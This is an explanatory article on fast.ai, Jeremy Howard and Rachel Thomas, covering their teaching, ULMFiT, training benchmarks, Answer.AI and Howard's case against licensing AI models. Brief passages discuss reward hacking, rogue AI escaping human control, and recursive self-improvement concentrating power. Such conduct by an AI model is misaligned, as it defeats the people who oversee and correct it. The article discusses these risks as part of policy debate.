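# fast.ai and Jeremy Howard's Opposition to Regulating AI Models

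## fast.ai's founders, courses and research

fast.ai is a small research and teaching group in deep learning, the kind of machine learning that trains many-layered neural networks on large numbers of examples. Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas, who are married, founded it in 2016 so that people without research degrees or big budgets could use the technique. Programmers know the group for a free course and a software library. It matters to AI policy because Howard later became one of the most prominent opponents of laws that would license AI developers or restrict who may have their models, and he argues from the convictions that led him to start fast.ai.

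Howard studied philosophy in Melbourne and spent eight years as a management consultant. He then founded the email provider FastMail and an insurance-pricing firm. He later became president of Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models, and in 2014 started Enlitic, which applied deep learning to medical diagnosis. Thomas earned a PhD in mathematics at Duke University, worked as a quantitative analyst and was an early engineer at Uber. At the University of San Francisco she was the first director of the Center for Applied Data Ethics. *About fast.ai* now lists her as a professor of practice at Queensland University of Technology.

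### Spreading the skill

Howard learned in two years at Enlitic that deep learning was far from helping most people. Training a model was slow manual work, and even the best practitioners could not tell beforehand whether it would succeed. In *Launching fast.ai*, Howard (2016) proposed giving the technique to specialists in other fields, who know which problems matter, have the data, and understand what would work in practice. He pointed out that Africa had 14 paediatric radiologists, and that software that could read X-rays would reach tens of millions of children there for the first time. His plan had four steps: teach more people, automate the training of models, write software that shows what happens inside them, and build example applications in neglected fields.

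That 2016 argument is mostly about usefulness, with little about control beyond a remark about leaving deep learning to "a small and exclusive group of mathematicians". In *A new old kind of R&D lab*, Howard (2023) gave control much more weight in retrospect, writing that he and Thomas had feared the centralisation of something so important. The two aims have different requirements. A radiologist who can train a model on her hospital's scans benefits from deep learning whoever leads the field, but whether she also gains any say over it depends on what she can do without the leaders' permission, which is central to Howard's later policy essays.

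The founders paid for fast.ai themselves. They took no grants and did no commercial work so that they could stay independent, as Howard recalls in *What on earth is going on with AI?*, an essay he wrote after GPT-4 was released in 2023.

fast.ai started with a course, Practical Deep Learning for Coders, which began as evening classes at the University of San Francisco. The group put the recordings online for free. Students only need to know how to program in Python. Most university teaching in the subject starts with the mathematics, but Howard and Thomas have students train a working model in the first lesson and introduce the theory as they need it. In a 2020 interview with Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine learning, Howard said that he had no technical background and that tenacity matters most in a student. According to a biography of Thomas on the events site Sched,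 over 100,000 people had taken the course by 2018, though it doesn't give the number who finished. Thomas's students have included a Canadian dairy farmer and doctors in Africa.

Because free videos alone do not change who signs up, fast.ai offered diversity fellowships, which helped people from underrepresented groups attend the San Francisco classes, and international fellowships, which let people abroad follow them live online.

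The group wrote the fastai library for the second step of the plan, automation. Howard and Gugger (2020) show in their paper *fastai* that five lines of code can adapt a network that already recognises everyday objects to a collection of pet photographs, in a couple of minutes on one GPU (a graphics processor, the chip on which most deep learning runs). The first line loads the library and the second downloads the pictures. The third sets some pictures aside for checking the results, which beginners often forget to do and the library does by default. The fourth fetches the existing network and replaces its last part with one that fits the new task, and the fifth trains it. Researchers can change any part of this process through the library's lower layers. Howard and Sylvain Gugger also wrote a book based on the library, *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch: AI Applications Without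 a PhD*.

Gugger, who had come to fast.ai as a student, left in 2020 for Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of the world's openly published models. In 2019 fast.ai also worked with Google on Swift for TensorFlow, an attempt to rebuild deep-learning tools on a faster language than Python. Google dropped the project in 2021. Howard's teaching moved on to language models in September 2023 with a 90-minute video, "A Hackers' Guide to Language Models". The programmer Willison writes in *15 posts tagged “jeremy-howard”* that the video covers how the models work, how to run them on one's own machine, and how to adapt Llama 2, a Meta model, to turn questions into database queries.

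### ULMFiT and the idea of fine-tuning

The group's best-known research is ULMFiT, short for Universal Language Model Fine-tuning. It is also a good introduction to the terms needed to understand the later policy dispute.

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Before training they are random. Training consists of giving the network an example, measuring the error in its output, and moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

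θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · ∇J(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the error, ∇J for the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. After many steps, the weights hold everything the network has learned. Anyone who has the weights and the fairly short program that runs them has the model.

A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, so nobody has to label its training examples, because the text itself contains the answers. Howard expected much from this simple task because good prediction requires knowledge. A model does better at completing a sentence about which US president signed a law in 1956, for example, if its weights encode something about presidents and dates. This first training produces a base model, which can continue a text but does no particular job. Fine-tuning means training the base model further, for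 a short time and on far fewer examples, until it does a specific job.

Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, did this in three stages:

1. They trained a base model on 28,595 Wikipedia articles, 103 million words in all. The network was an LSTM, a design that reads text one word at a time and carries a memory forward.
2. They went on training it to predict words, now on text from the task at hand, for instance film reviews. This stage needs no labels.
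3. They added two new layers that output a category, such as "positive" or "negative", and trained the result on labelled examples.

Training in the later stages can erase what the model learned in the first. Howard and Ruder used several techniques to prevent this. They gave lower layers, which hold more general knowledge, smaller learning rates. Each layer's rate was that of the layer above divided by 2.6, so a rate of 0.01 at the top would give about 0.0038 one layer down. The rates rose to their peak in the first tenth of the training and then fell slowly. In the third stage, they trained only the last layer at first and added one more layer with each pass through the data.

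They tested the method on six standard collections. The figures are the percentage of texts that a model put in the wrong category.

| Collection | Task | Training examples | Previous best error | ULMFiT error | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | film reviews, 2 classes | 25,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 22% |
| TREC-6 | questions, 6 classes | 5,500 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 8%, not significant |
| AG | news topics, 4 classes | 120,000 | 6.57 | 5.01 | 24% |
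| DBpedia | encyclopedia topics, 14 classes | 560,000 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 5% |
| Yelp, two-way | business reviews, 2 classes | 560,000 | 2.64 | 2.16 | 18% |
| Yelp, five-way | business reviews, 5 classes | 650,000 | 30.58 | 29.98 | 2% |

The abstract gives the improvement as 18–24% "on the majority of datasets", but that holds for only three of the six. The IMDb result averages two models, one processing text forwards and one backwards; a single model had an error rate of 5.3%. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) reports somewhat worse numbers from a rerun of the published code. These caveats don't undo the main finding that one plain network with one recipe matched or beat systems other researchers had built specially for each task.

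The result with few labels mattered more for fast.ai's purposes, because hospitals and small firms lack labelled data. With only 100 labelled film reviews, ULMFiT did as well as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. When Howard and Ruder also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews in the second stage of training, it matched a network trained on 10,000 labelled ones. Training also took little computation. In an interview from early 2026, published as Solveit's *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard recalled that the Wikipedia stage took one night on a gaming GPU, the second stage about an hour, and the last a few minutes.

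Howard claims too much for this work on *About fast.ai*, which credits him with creating the system "at the heart of all of today's major language models" and gives ChatGPT and Gemini as examples. Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, had already trained an LSTM to predict words and then used its weights as the starting point for a classifier. Their error on IMDb was 7.64% with this method and 7.24% with a variant in which the network learns to reproduce its input. ULMFiT beat two earlier systems that shared the IMDb record of 5.9%. One of them, from Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, started from Dai and Le's kind of pre-training.

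In the 2026 interview, Howard first called ULMFiT the first of its kind, then corrected himself to "kind of the first or second" and argued that Dai had missed the essential point, which is that the first training must use general text. His argument has some merit. Dai and Le trained on the film reviews themselves or on similar reviews from Amazon, and Howard and Ruder's own tests suggest that training on Wikipedia first helped, mainly where data were scarce. Without it, the error on held-back examples rose from 5.00% to 5.63% for IMDb and from 5.38% to 5.52% for AG. On TREC-6, which has only a few thousand short questions, the error nearly doubled, from 5.69% to 10.67%.

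OpenAI's first GPT paper, *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, followed within months. In it, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues name Dai and Le together with Howard and Ruder as the closest earlier work. Like Howard and Ruder, they first trained their model on general text, some 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it for each task. They replaced the LSTM with a Transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since, because LSTMs cope badly with connections over long stretches of text. They also dropped the layer-by-layer unfreezing, and cite Howard and Ruder as an example of "intricate learning schemes" that their approach could do without. Howard's essay on GPT-4 is more modest than his biography. He writes that ULMFiT was largely forgotten by the time fine-tuning came back, and that the instruction training behind ChatGPT went far beyond it.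 ULMFiT was probably the most convincing early demonstration of general training followed by adaptation, the sequence that today's models share, but it did not originate that sequence or contribute to the Transformer.

The division of labour that fine-tuning allows matters more to the rest of Howard's thinking than who came first. He told the interviewer that one person has to train a really big model once, and everyone else can then adapt it. This works only if that person shares the weights, as Howard and Ruder did with theirs.

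### DAWNBench and training on small budgets

Fine-tuning makes the second user's work cheap. In 2018 fast.ai set out to show that the first training could be cheap as well. DAWNBench was a contest that Stanford University ran from November 2017 to April 2018, and it ranked entries by the time and money they needed to reach a fixed accuracy. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) gives the target as 93%, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's five best guesses. The second image task, CIFAR-10, uses small pictures in ten categories. A group of fast.ai students and Howard decided to enter ten days before the deadline. Petrik (2018), in *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, lists the outcome:

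| Task | Entry | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | organisers' starting entry | 8 older Nvidia GPUs | 10 days 11 hours | $1,112.64 |
| ImageNet | fast.ai | 8 Nvidia V100 GPUs | 2 h 58 min | $72.50 |
| ImageNet | Intel | 128 machines without GPUs | 3 h 26 min | – |
| ImageNet | Google, fastest | half a "pod" of Google's own chips | 30 min | – |
| ImageNet | Google, cheapest | one machine with Google's own chips | – | $49.30 |
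| CIFAR-10 | fast.ai, fastest | 8 Nvidia V100 GPUs | 2 min 54 s | – |
| CIFAR-10 | fast.ai, cheapest | one rented machine | – | $0.26 |

fast.ai won both training prizes for CIFAR-10 but neither of the overall training prizes for ImageNet. In *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, Howard (2018) still claims the lowest actual cost for ImageNet. The $25 is what the group paid for discounted spare cloud capacity, whereas the organisers priced every entry at the full rate.

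The students got their speed from training techniques. For CIFAR-10 they used a method by Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory that raises the learning rate far above usual in the middle of training. No academic venue had accepted Smith's paper, and Gugger had the method working within a day of hearing about it in class. For ImageNet they began with images 128 pixels wide and finished with images 288 pixels wide, because a network can learn roughly what a dog looks like without fine detail. They also stored numbers at half the usual precision, which the newest GPUs process much faster.

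That August Howard worked with a former student and a researcher from a US Defense Department unit to train a model on ImageNet in 18 minutes, using 128 rented V100s. *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (Howard, 2018) puts the cost at around $40. DAWNBench's figure for the three-hour run implies a full rate of about $24 an hour for each machine of eight GPUs. At that rate the 18-minute run would have cost nearer $117, so the $40 presumably also reflects discounted capacity. In November 2018 the British firm Myrtle.AI announced that it had beaten the group's winning CIFAR-10 time with an eighth of the GPUs and at a quarter of the cost, according to a company release on Cambridge Network, *sets new deep learning standard* (2018).

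Howard took these results as evidence against the idea that big results need big computers, writing, "It's never been true, and there's no reason that will change." The contest doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it measured the cost of reaching an accuracy that others had already reached. Clever methods cut that cost more than tenfold in half a year. The contest did not test whether a small team can set a new record, and in language modelling the evidence went against him. In 2024 Howard's next organisation explained its first project by saying that "only the largest models produce the best results".

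### Answer.AI

That organisation is Answer.AI, which Howard launched in December 2023 with Eric Ries, the author of *The Lean Startup*. Decibel, a venture capital firm, invested US$10 million. Capital Brief's *Google AI leads among latest investors in Australian AI pioneer's new startup* reported that individual investors added US$8 million in 2024, among them Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, two of the leaders of Google's Gemini project. Unlike fast.ai, Answer.AI is a business, though it is chartered as a public benefit company. Howard gave it fast.ai's mission of making AI more accessible, which it pursues by selling useful products built on existing models. It does not try to build artificial general intelligence.

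Its first release, in March 2024, is the clearest worked example of what Howard means by access. *You can now train a 70b language model at home* (2024) describes software for fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a desktop computer. The obstacle was memory. A weight normally takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so the weights alone fill

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

The best data-centre GPUs of the time had 80 GB and cost about $40,000 each. Gaming GPUs were nearly as fast for a tenth of the price or less, but stopped at 24 GB. The first remedy is to round each weight off to one of 16 values, which takes 4 bits, or half a byte:

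70 billion × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB.

That is still too much for one gaming card, but two cards have 48 GB between them, so each can hold half the weights, 17.5 GB, with 6.5 GB to spare. Software from Meta splits the model this way and copies pieces between the cards as each layer needs them, so both cards work at the same time.

Training changes weights by tiny amounts, which is impossible once rounding has left each weight only 16 possible values. A method by Tim Dettmers of the University of Washington and colleagues avoids this problem by leaving the rounded weights unchanged and training small additional matrices beside them, normally less than 1% of the size of the model. For a model with 70 billion weights, that means fewer than 700 million new numbers, or under 1.4 GB at 16 bits each. The spare memory must also hold the intermediate results of training, so the team made room by recomputing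 some of these when needed and moving idle weights to the computer's ordinary memory.

A machine with two such cards cost under $10,000 to buy or about 60 cents an hour to rent. The team called the software an early test version and published no benchmarks with it. The title uses the word "train", but Willison noted at the time that the release was about fine-tuning an existing model, not necessarily training one from scratch. The 70 billion weights must come from someone who could afford the data centre, and the owner of the desktop must be able to download them. If a law kept such weights off the internet, the software would have no model to fine-tune.

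Answer.AI has also trained small base models. In December 2024 it released ModernBERT with the French company LightOn, described in *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024). BERT, a 2018 Google model, learned to fill in missing words, and developers fine-tune it to sort or search text rather than write it. ModernBERT does the same job, but it was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with BERT's 3.3 billion, and can read passages of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with BERT's 512. The larger of its two versions has 395 million weights, few enough to run on cheap hardware. *Finally, a Replacement for BERT* lists content moderation and finding personal details in documents among ModernBERT's uses.

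Other releases include FastHTML, a tool for building web applications in Python. The lab's main product is now Solveit, an environment where people write code and solve problems with a language model in small steps, checking each one before continuing. In the 2026 interview, Howard complained that most AI coding tools produce software nobody understands.

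## The harms Howard and Thomas put first

Howard was warning about AI before fast.ai existed. In December 2014 he gave a talk in Brussels called *The wonderful and terrifying implications of computers that can learn*. To show the wonderful implications for medicine, he demonstrated software sorting car photographs, which stood in for medical images. He said one person could now do in 15 minutes what used to take five or six people about seven years. The terrifying implication was job loss. Services provide over 80% of jobs in much of the rich world, and Howard said computers had just learned to do exactly what those jobs consist of. He doubted new occupations would make up for the loss, because building such systems takes very few people.

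He also gave a reason why the disruption might not end. The Industrial Revolution upset society for a time, but things settled once engines were in use everywhere. Computers that get better at intellectual work can help build better computers, so the machine learning revolution "never settles down". Researchers call this process recursive self-improvement. Many who fear that AI will escape human control start from the same process, but Howard's conclusion in 2014 was economic. He wanted societies to start adapting their social and economic structures immediately because he expected computers to be far ahead within five years. In *What on earth is going on with AI?* he said that GPT-4 had brought roughly the moment he predicted, some years late, and that he had seen no significant progress on the problems in the meantime.

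### Thomas's work on ethics and power

Thomas concentrated on harms that had already happened. The University of San Francisco (2019) launched her Center for Applied Data Ethics that August with $750,000 from the foundation of craigslist founder Craig Newmark. That November, she gave examples in *Concerned about the impacts of data misuse?* (2019). An algorithm applied to over 200 million patients was more likely to recommend extra care for fairly healthy white patients than for sicker black patients, and a Russian influence operation used 73 Facebook pages in six African countries. BigDATAwire (2019) reported that the centre also wanted to propose data ethics laws that were not "written by corporate lobbyists". So Howard's later campaign against one type of AI law did not come from a general dislike of regulation at fast.ai.

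Thomas also created a data ethics course, which became compulsory for the university's master's students in data science. In 2020 she released a free online version, now called Practical Data Ethics. In *Applied Data Ethics, a new free course* (2020), she explained that she had chosen topics "causing real harm right now". The course starts with cases of disinformation and bias and leaves the theory until later, like fast.ai's deep-learning course. It then covers surveillance, the incentives of Silicon Valley investors, and algorithmic colonialism, in which technology from rich countries can extend their control over poorer ones.

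Thomas states her position most fully in *AI and Power* (2023), the edited text of a talk from late 2021. One of its main examples is Tammy Dobbs, an American with cerebral palsy who needed help to get out of bed. Her state adopted an algorithm to decide how much care people received, and a bug in the code wrongly cut hers. When she asked why, officials said only that the algorithm had determined it. Thomas argues that even a good explanation would not have been enough, because Dobbs needed recourse, a way to get the decision changed. It took a long court case to reveal the error. Thomas wants designers to include, from the start, ways to dispute a system's results.

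Automation centralises power, she argues, because whoever runs such a system can apply one rule to everybody at almost no extra cost. Under its Robodebt scheme, the Australian government went from issuing 20,000 welfare debts a year to 20,000 a week, many of them false. Most people lacked the documents to contest them. Automation also makes it harder to establish who is responsible. The creator of the American care algorithm blamed policymakers, who could blame the people who had installed it. Accurate systems can do harm too, since police who use facial recognition to identify protesters threaten civil rights even when the software works.

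All of these harms come from how an institution uses a system, which fits Howard's later view that laws should regulate use. They give less support to his case for open weights. Dobbs needed an official with the authority to correct the software's output, and being able to download the software would have helped her little.

### When the measure replaces the goal

Thomas and her colleague David Uminsky also studied why systems that score well can do damage. In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, Thomas and Uminsky (2020) observe that people often cannot measure what they want, so they measure something that tends to go along with it, as school authorities use test scores to stand for good teaching. Once the measure becomes a target, people look for the easiest way to raise it, which may do nothing for the goal or even harm it. The economist Charles Goodhart described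 this pattern in 1975, after central banks had targeted statistics that used to move with inflation and the link had broken down. Deep learning has this problem from the beginning, because the error that training reduces is both a measure and, by definition, the target, and computers are very good at reducing it.

Their most detailed case doesn't involve AI. In the 2000s England's health service put hospitals under heavy pressure to shorten emergency department waits. It wanted prompt treatment and measured this by how many patients staff saw within four hours. Some hospitals cancelled planned operations to free staff for the emergency room, which shortened the measured waits but lengthened others. Some left patients queuing in ambulances, presumably so that the clock would not start. Some moved stretchers into hallways and called them beds. Official figures put the share of patients seen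 in time at 90%, but in a survey only 69% of patients said they had been. Faulty memory might explain part of that gap, but the waiting-time figures also left out the harm from cancelled operations.

YouTube's software optimised for the hours people spent watching, which Google took as a sign that they were happy with what they found. Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, says this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who believe that the rest of the media is lying watch more YouTube. The software could produce this result without anyone at Google intending it.

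Thomas and Uminsky propose three remedies. Organisations should use several measures, because several are harder to game than one. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria. Organisations should also combine numbers with people's own accounts of what happened, and involve those affected, including in the choice of measures. This is good advice for managers who oversee a system, but it helps less with training, where engineers still have to combine their measures into one number for the computer to reduce.

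The paper distinguishes such cases from reward hacking, in which an algorithm finds a loophole in its own scoring without human help. Both have the same cause, though. Much of the fear of rogue AI is a fear of reward hacking by far more capable systems, so the harms Thomas put first share a cause with the ones she thought received too much attention.

### Thomas's return to AI

Thomas left the field in 2023, exhausted by opposing companies with vastly more money, and took a master's degree in microbiology and immunology. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025) describes another case of misleading scores, this time from biology. In a widely read paper, researchers trained a model on 22 million enzymes and used it to predict what 450 unknown ones do. They had tested the model on separate data in the usual way, but the microbiologist Valérie de Crécy-Lagard had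 studied one of the enzymes for over a decade and knew its prediction was wrong. She went on to find hundreds of errors, as Thomas (2026) recounts in *Risks and Limitations of AI in the Life Sciences*. A public database already listed 135 of the supposedly novel enzymes. De Crécy-Lagard's correction was rejected several times before a journal accepted it.

In *I Don't Want a Learning Dashboard for My Child* (2026), Thomas applies the argument about metrics to schools, where teachers drill reading skills on short passages while many children go a whole year without reading a novel. She thinks much educational AI makes this worse. *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026) is about programmers who let AI write large amounts of code that nobody reads. She compares them to gamblers at slot machines that play a winning tune when the player has lost money. Her evidence includes a study by the evaluation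 group METR, in which developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when they had worked 19% slower.

Thomas now works at Answer.AI. In *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* (2026), she agrees with many of the public's complaints about AI but still finds it useful. She writes that a decade after she and Howard founded fast.ai, a handful of billionaires who run the top labs "hold more power than ever before", which amounts to admitting that wider access to AI skills has not been enough to prevent this concentration of power.

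### Howard on GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. Many academics called this a publicity stunt, but *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) is much more sympathetic to OpenAI than Howard's later views would suggest. He had been warning about the misuse of language models for a while, and he thought people needed to see what one could do before they would take the problem seriously.

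He began by working out how long the decision would keep such a model from others. OpenAI's previous model had taken eight GPUs a month to train, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights. That suggested ten rented eight-GPU servers for a month, at $7.34 an hour each:

10 × $7.34 × 24 × 30 ≈ $53,000.

Howard rounded this to $50,000, then doubled it to $100,000 to allow for trial and error. He thought another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months to copy the model, and he saw value in that delay. Security researchers who find a software flaw are expected to help others prepare before they publish the details. Howard was not sure he wanted AI researchers to treat zero-day threats, which are attacks through flaws that nobody has had time to fix, as acceptable. The comparison is imperfect because the public has no protection against convincing lies that is equivalent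 to a software fix.

The delay would not stop the people Howard feared most. He thought the most likely misuse was a foreign power spending the $100,000 to escalate its disinformation and swing an election. The only practical defence he could see was for many people to use the same tools to detect and answer the disinformation, and withholding the model kept it from small organisations that might help. He therefore expected misuse to come sooner if OpenAI released the model, but defences to be weaker if it did not. He wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release it.

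Others were more certain, and the online magazine The Gradient published both *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. The second piece describes a flood of fake public comments against net neutrality, which investigators could spot because they followed a template. GPT-2 could have worded each one differently. Five years later Jack Clark, who had been at OpenAI when it withheld the model, concluded that people like him tended to foresee real risks but misjudge when they would arrive. Willison, in *GPT-2 five years later*, adds that training a model of that class now costs about $20. As Howard had said, withholding GPT-2 could only have gained time.

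### The dispute over extinction

Howard was still undecided when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The release left him uneasy, and over two months he interviewed 54 people, from the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru to Ajeya Cotra, who works on the risks of advanced AI. He ended up with pairs of opposing claims and found the arguments for both sides fairly compelling. One pair was that AI is so dangerous that a few trusted bodies must control it, and that concentrating control in this way is itself among the gravest threats society has faced. He planned chapters for and against slowing AI down, and he advised most firmly against rushing into decisions that would be hard to undo.

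On 30 May 2023, AI researchers and company leaders published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The philosopher Seth Lazar, Howard and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They objected to ranking the risk so high, but did not dismiss it and allowed that recent progress might have increased it.

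Howard and Thomas argued that a person using AI could do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. Misuse would plausibly come first, because a criminal needs only a useful tool, whereas a rogue AI must also act on its own against its makers' wishes. But this premise makes it harder to defend publishing weights, since criminals can download them too. Howard would have to rely on the answer he gave about GPT-2, that many defenders with the same tools can beat the criminals.

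The authors also distrusted the company leaders who had signed, because these leaders were best placed to gain power from AI and were calling for regulations that would cement it. This is a good reason to examine the leaders' proposals closely, but it is weak evidence about the size of the risk. Many of the signatories were also academics with no AI company to protect.

The argument is mainly about urgency. Lazar and colleagues wrote that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. If, as seemed likelier, the signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet" and needed a scientific advance that nobody could foresee, then harms already under way should come first. Lazar and colleagues wanted institutions that reduce present risks and are also ready for new ones. They said this "definitely means applying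 the precautionary principle", the rule that uncertainty about a grave harm does not excuse failing to guard against it.

The best reply is that a distant danger can still need work now. If it might arrive in ten years and preparing for it takes eight, work has to start within two. When the date is uncertain, the earliest possible dates matter most because they leave the least time to prepare. Howard reasoned this way in 2014, when he called for immediate preparation for machines he expected in five years. In his 2023 essay, he pointed out that experts had warned of a pandemic for decades, yet the world was still unprepared for COVID.

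Institutions built for today's harms would meet part of this need. A regulator that can inspect Robodebt has staff and legal powers it could use on other systems. But recourse, the remedy Thomas stresses most, comes after the damage, so it can't help with extinction. Keeping control of a system more capable than its makers also takes technical research that a welfare agency has no reason to fund. The two fears sometimes overlap. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, discusses with the researcher Rose Hadshar a scenario in which rapid self-improvement puts one company's AI so far ahead that the company's executives come to dominate the world. Anyone who worries about concentrated power, as Howard and Thomas do, has reason to care how soon that could happen.

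Thomas has been sceptical about such timing. In January 2026 she wrote that the leading labs had consistently overstated how fast their tools would improve, and recalled neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists by 2021. Her evidence on programming is now out of date. The METR study tested tools from early 2025, and as Birchtree's *The data has changed* points out, METR itself said the study was not evidence about most developers. In November 2026 METR reported that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tests on coding tasks. The best public models now succeed half the time on tasks with checkable answers that take a person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

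Forecasts have moved closer as well. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation only around 2040, but in a debate that month he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Narayanan, writing with Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), expects capabilities to keep rising quickly, but thinks that people and organisations will adapt slowly and that this will determine how fast AI has effects.

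These forecasts are about ability, and a very capable system won't necessarily go rogue. "A way off yet" was a fair description in May 2023, and no AI has escaped human control since. But it is now a weak reason to put off work on the danger, because even by Erdil's odds there is a one-in-five chance that only about two years remain.

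## Howard's argument that licensing AI models concentrates power

In 2023 Jade Leung of OpenAI and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI showed Howard early drafts of a white paper on AI regulation that they were writing with others, so that he could look for weaknesses. Yonadav Shavit, a co-author, helped him strengthen his criticism. Howard then widened it to cover any law that regulates the training of models, because the European Parliament had just added sweeping rules of that kind to its version of the EU's AI Act. He published the result as *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), dated 10 July. A Marginal Revolution post from that month, *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), quotes the essay and endorses its "basic truths", which confirms the July date even though the essay's web address suggests November.

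### What the white paper proposed

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) discussed frontier models, which are highly capable general-purpose models whose abilities might threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They thought such models were hard to regulate because nobody can reliably predict what a new one will be able to do, and because users keep finding ways around safeguards. Models also spread quickly. Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within a week people had posted the weights online. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. Rules for particular industries would miss criminals who pick up such copies.

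Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to see that safety standards were developed, know who was training frontier models, and have a way to enforce the standards. Governments could give a supervisor the power to punish violations, or they could require companies to get a license to deploy a frontier model and potentially even to train one. Developers would assess a model's dangers, let outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. Anderljung and colleagues called the open publication of models an important public good, but thought it might be prudent to hold back dangerous frontier capabilities until developers could show that deployment was safe. They suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ operations, which was perhaps more than anyone had used by then. They admitted that their definition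 of frontier models was too imprecise for a law.

### Howard's case against it

Howard's argument has five steps:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee it will never do harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the public away from the weights and allow only a narrow service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.
2. People with full access can study the weights, fine-tune them and use the model without limits. This gives them far more power than the customers of the service.
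3. They can also use the model to build better ones, so their lead grows.
4. Everyone else who wants power will try to get the weights by bribery, blackmail or theft, or will pay to train a model. Limits on computation fail too, because people can train a model together over the internet on ordinary gaming computers. Only surveillance of all computers could prevent that.
5. It is safer to give everyone the full power of AI, because most people will use it to create and protect, and experts everywhere can help to find and counter threats.

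Howard expected that licensing AI models would divide society into "haves" and "have-nots" and undo the Enlightenment's gains in spreading education, the vote and technology. He called this the "dislightenment".

Howard applied the argument only to a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. He conceded that if progress levels off before then, the proposed rules would at worst be unnecessary and give some companies too much influence over a fairly valuable market, and "we can live with it". Whether developers can make a model safe before release became a central dispute in California in 2024.

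### How much power full access gives

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms, Mythos 5 for a few vetted partners and Fable 5 for the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives test results that closely fit Howard's description. Mythos 5 did far better than Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, at tasks such as writing software attacks. Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, because its safeguards pass such requests to the older model. The public therefore got a much weaker tool for such tasks than the partners did.

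Customers can also lose access to a service suddenly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*, three days after the release the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. The company had no practical way to exclude them on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. But the episode also counts against Howard's warning that whoever holds the best models could become more powerful than any state, since a single government order made a leading lab turn off its best products.

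Evidence on self-improvement comes mostly from Anthropic, which has an interest in impressing investors. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code the company adopted. Anthropic also regularly asks new models to speed up a small training program. In May 2025 its model made the program about 3 times as fast, and by April 2026 a newer one made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Research as a whole has sped up much less, partly because people must still review the code. In June Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, and its September 2026 *System Card* for Fable 5.1 described the effect on its research as "in line with current trends".

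Whether the leaders are pulling away depends on the measure. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander estimates that the best open-weight models, those whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones for several years. Over the same period progress has accelerated. Anthropic reports that the length of task a model can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. If the delay stays at six months, the leader's advantage in task length has gone from

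2^(6/7) ≈ 1.8 times to 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8 times.

By this measure the gap has grown, as Howard expected, but it did so without a licensing law. He knew licensing was not the only cause, and pointed to Google's large store of data and its own chips. A licence requirement would therefore add to an existing trend.

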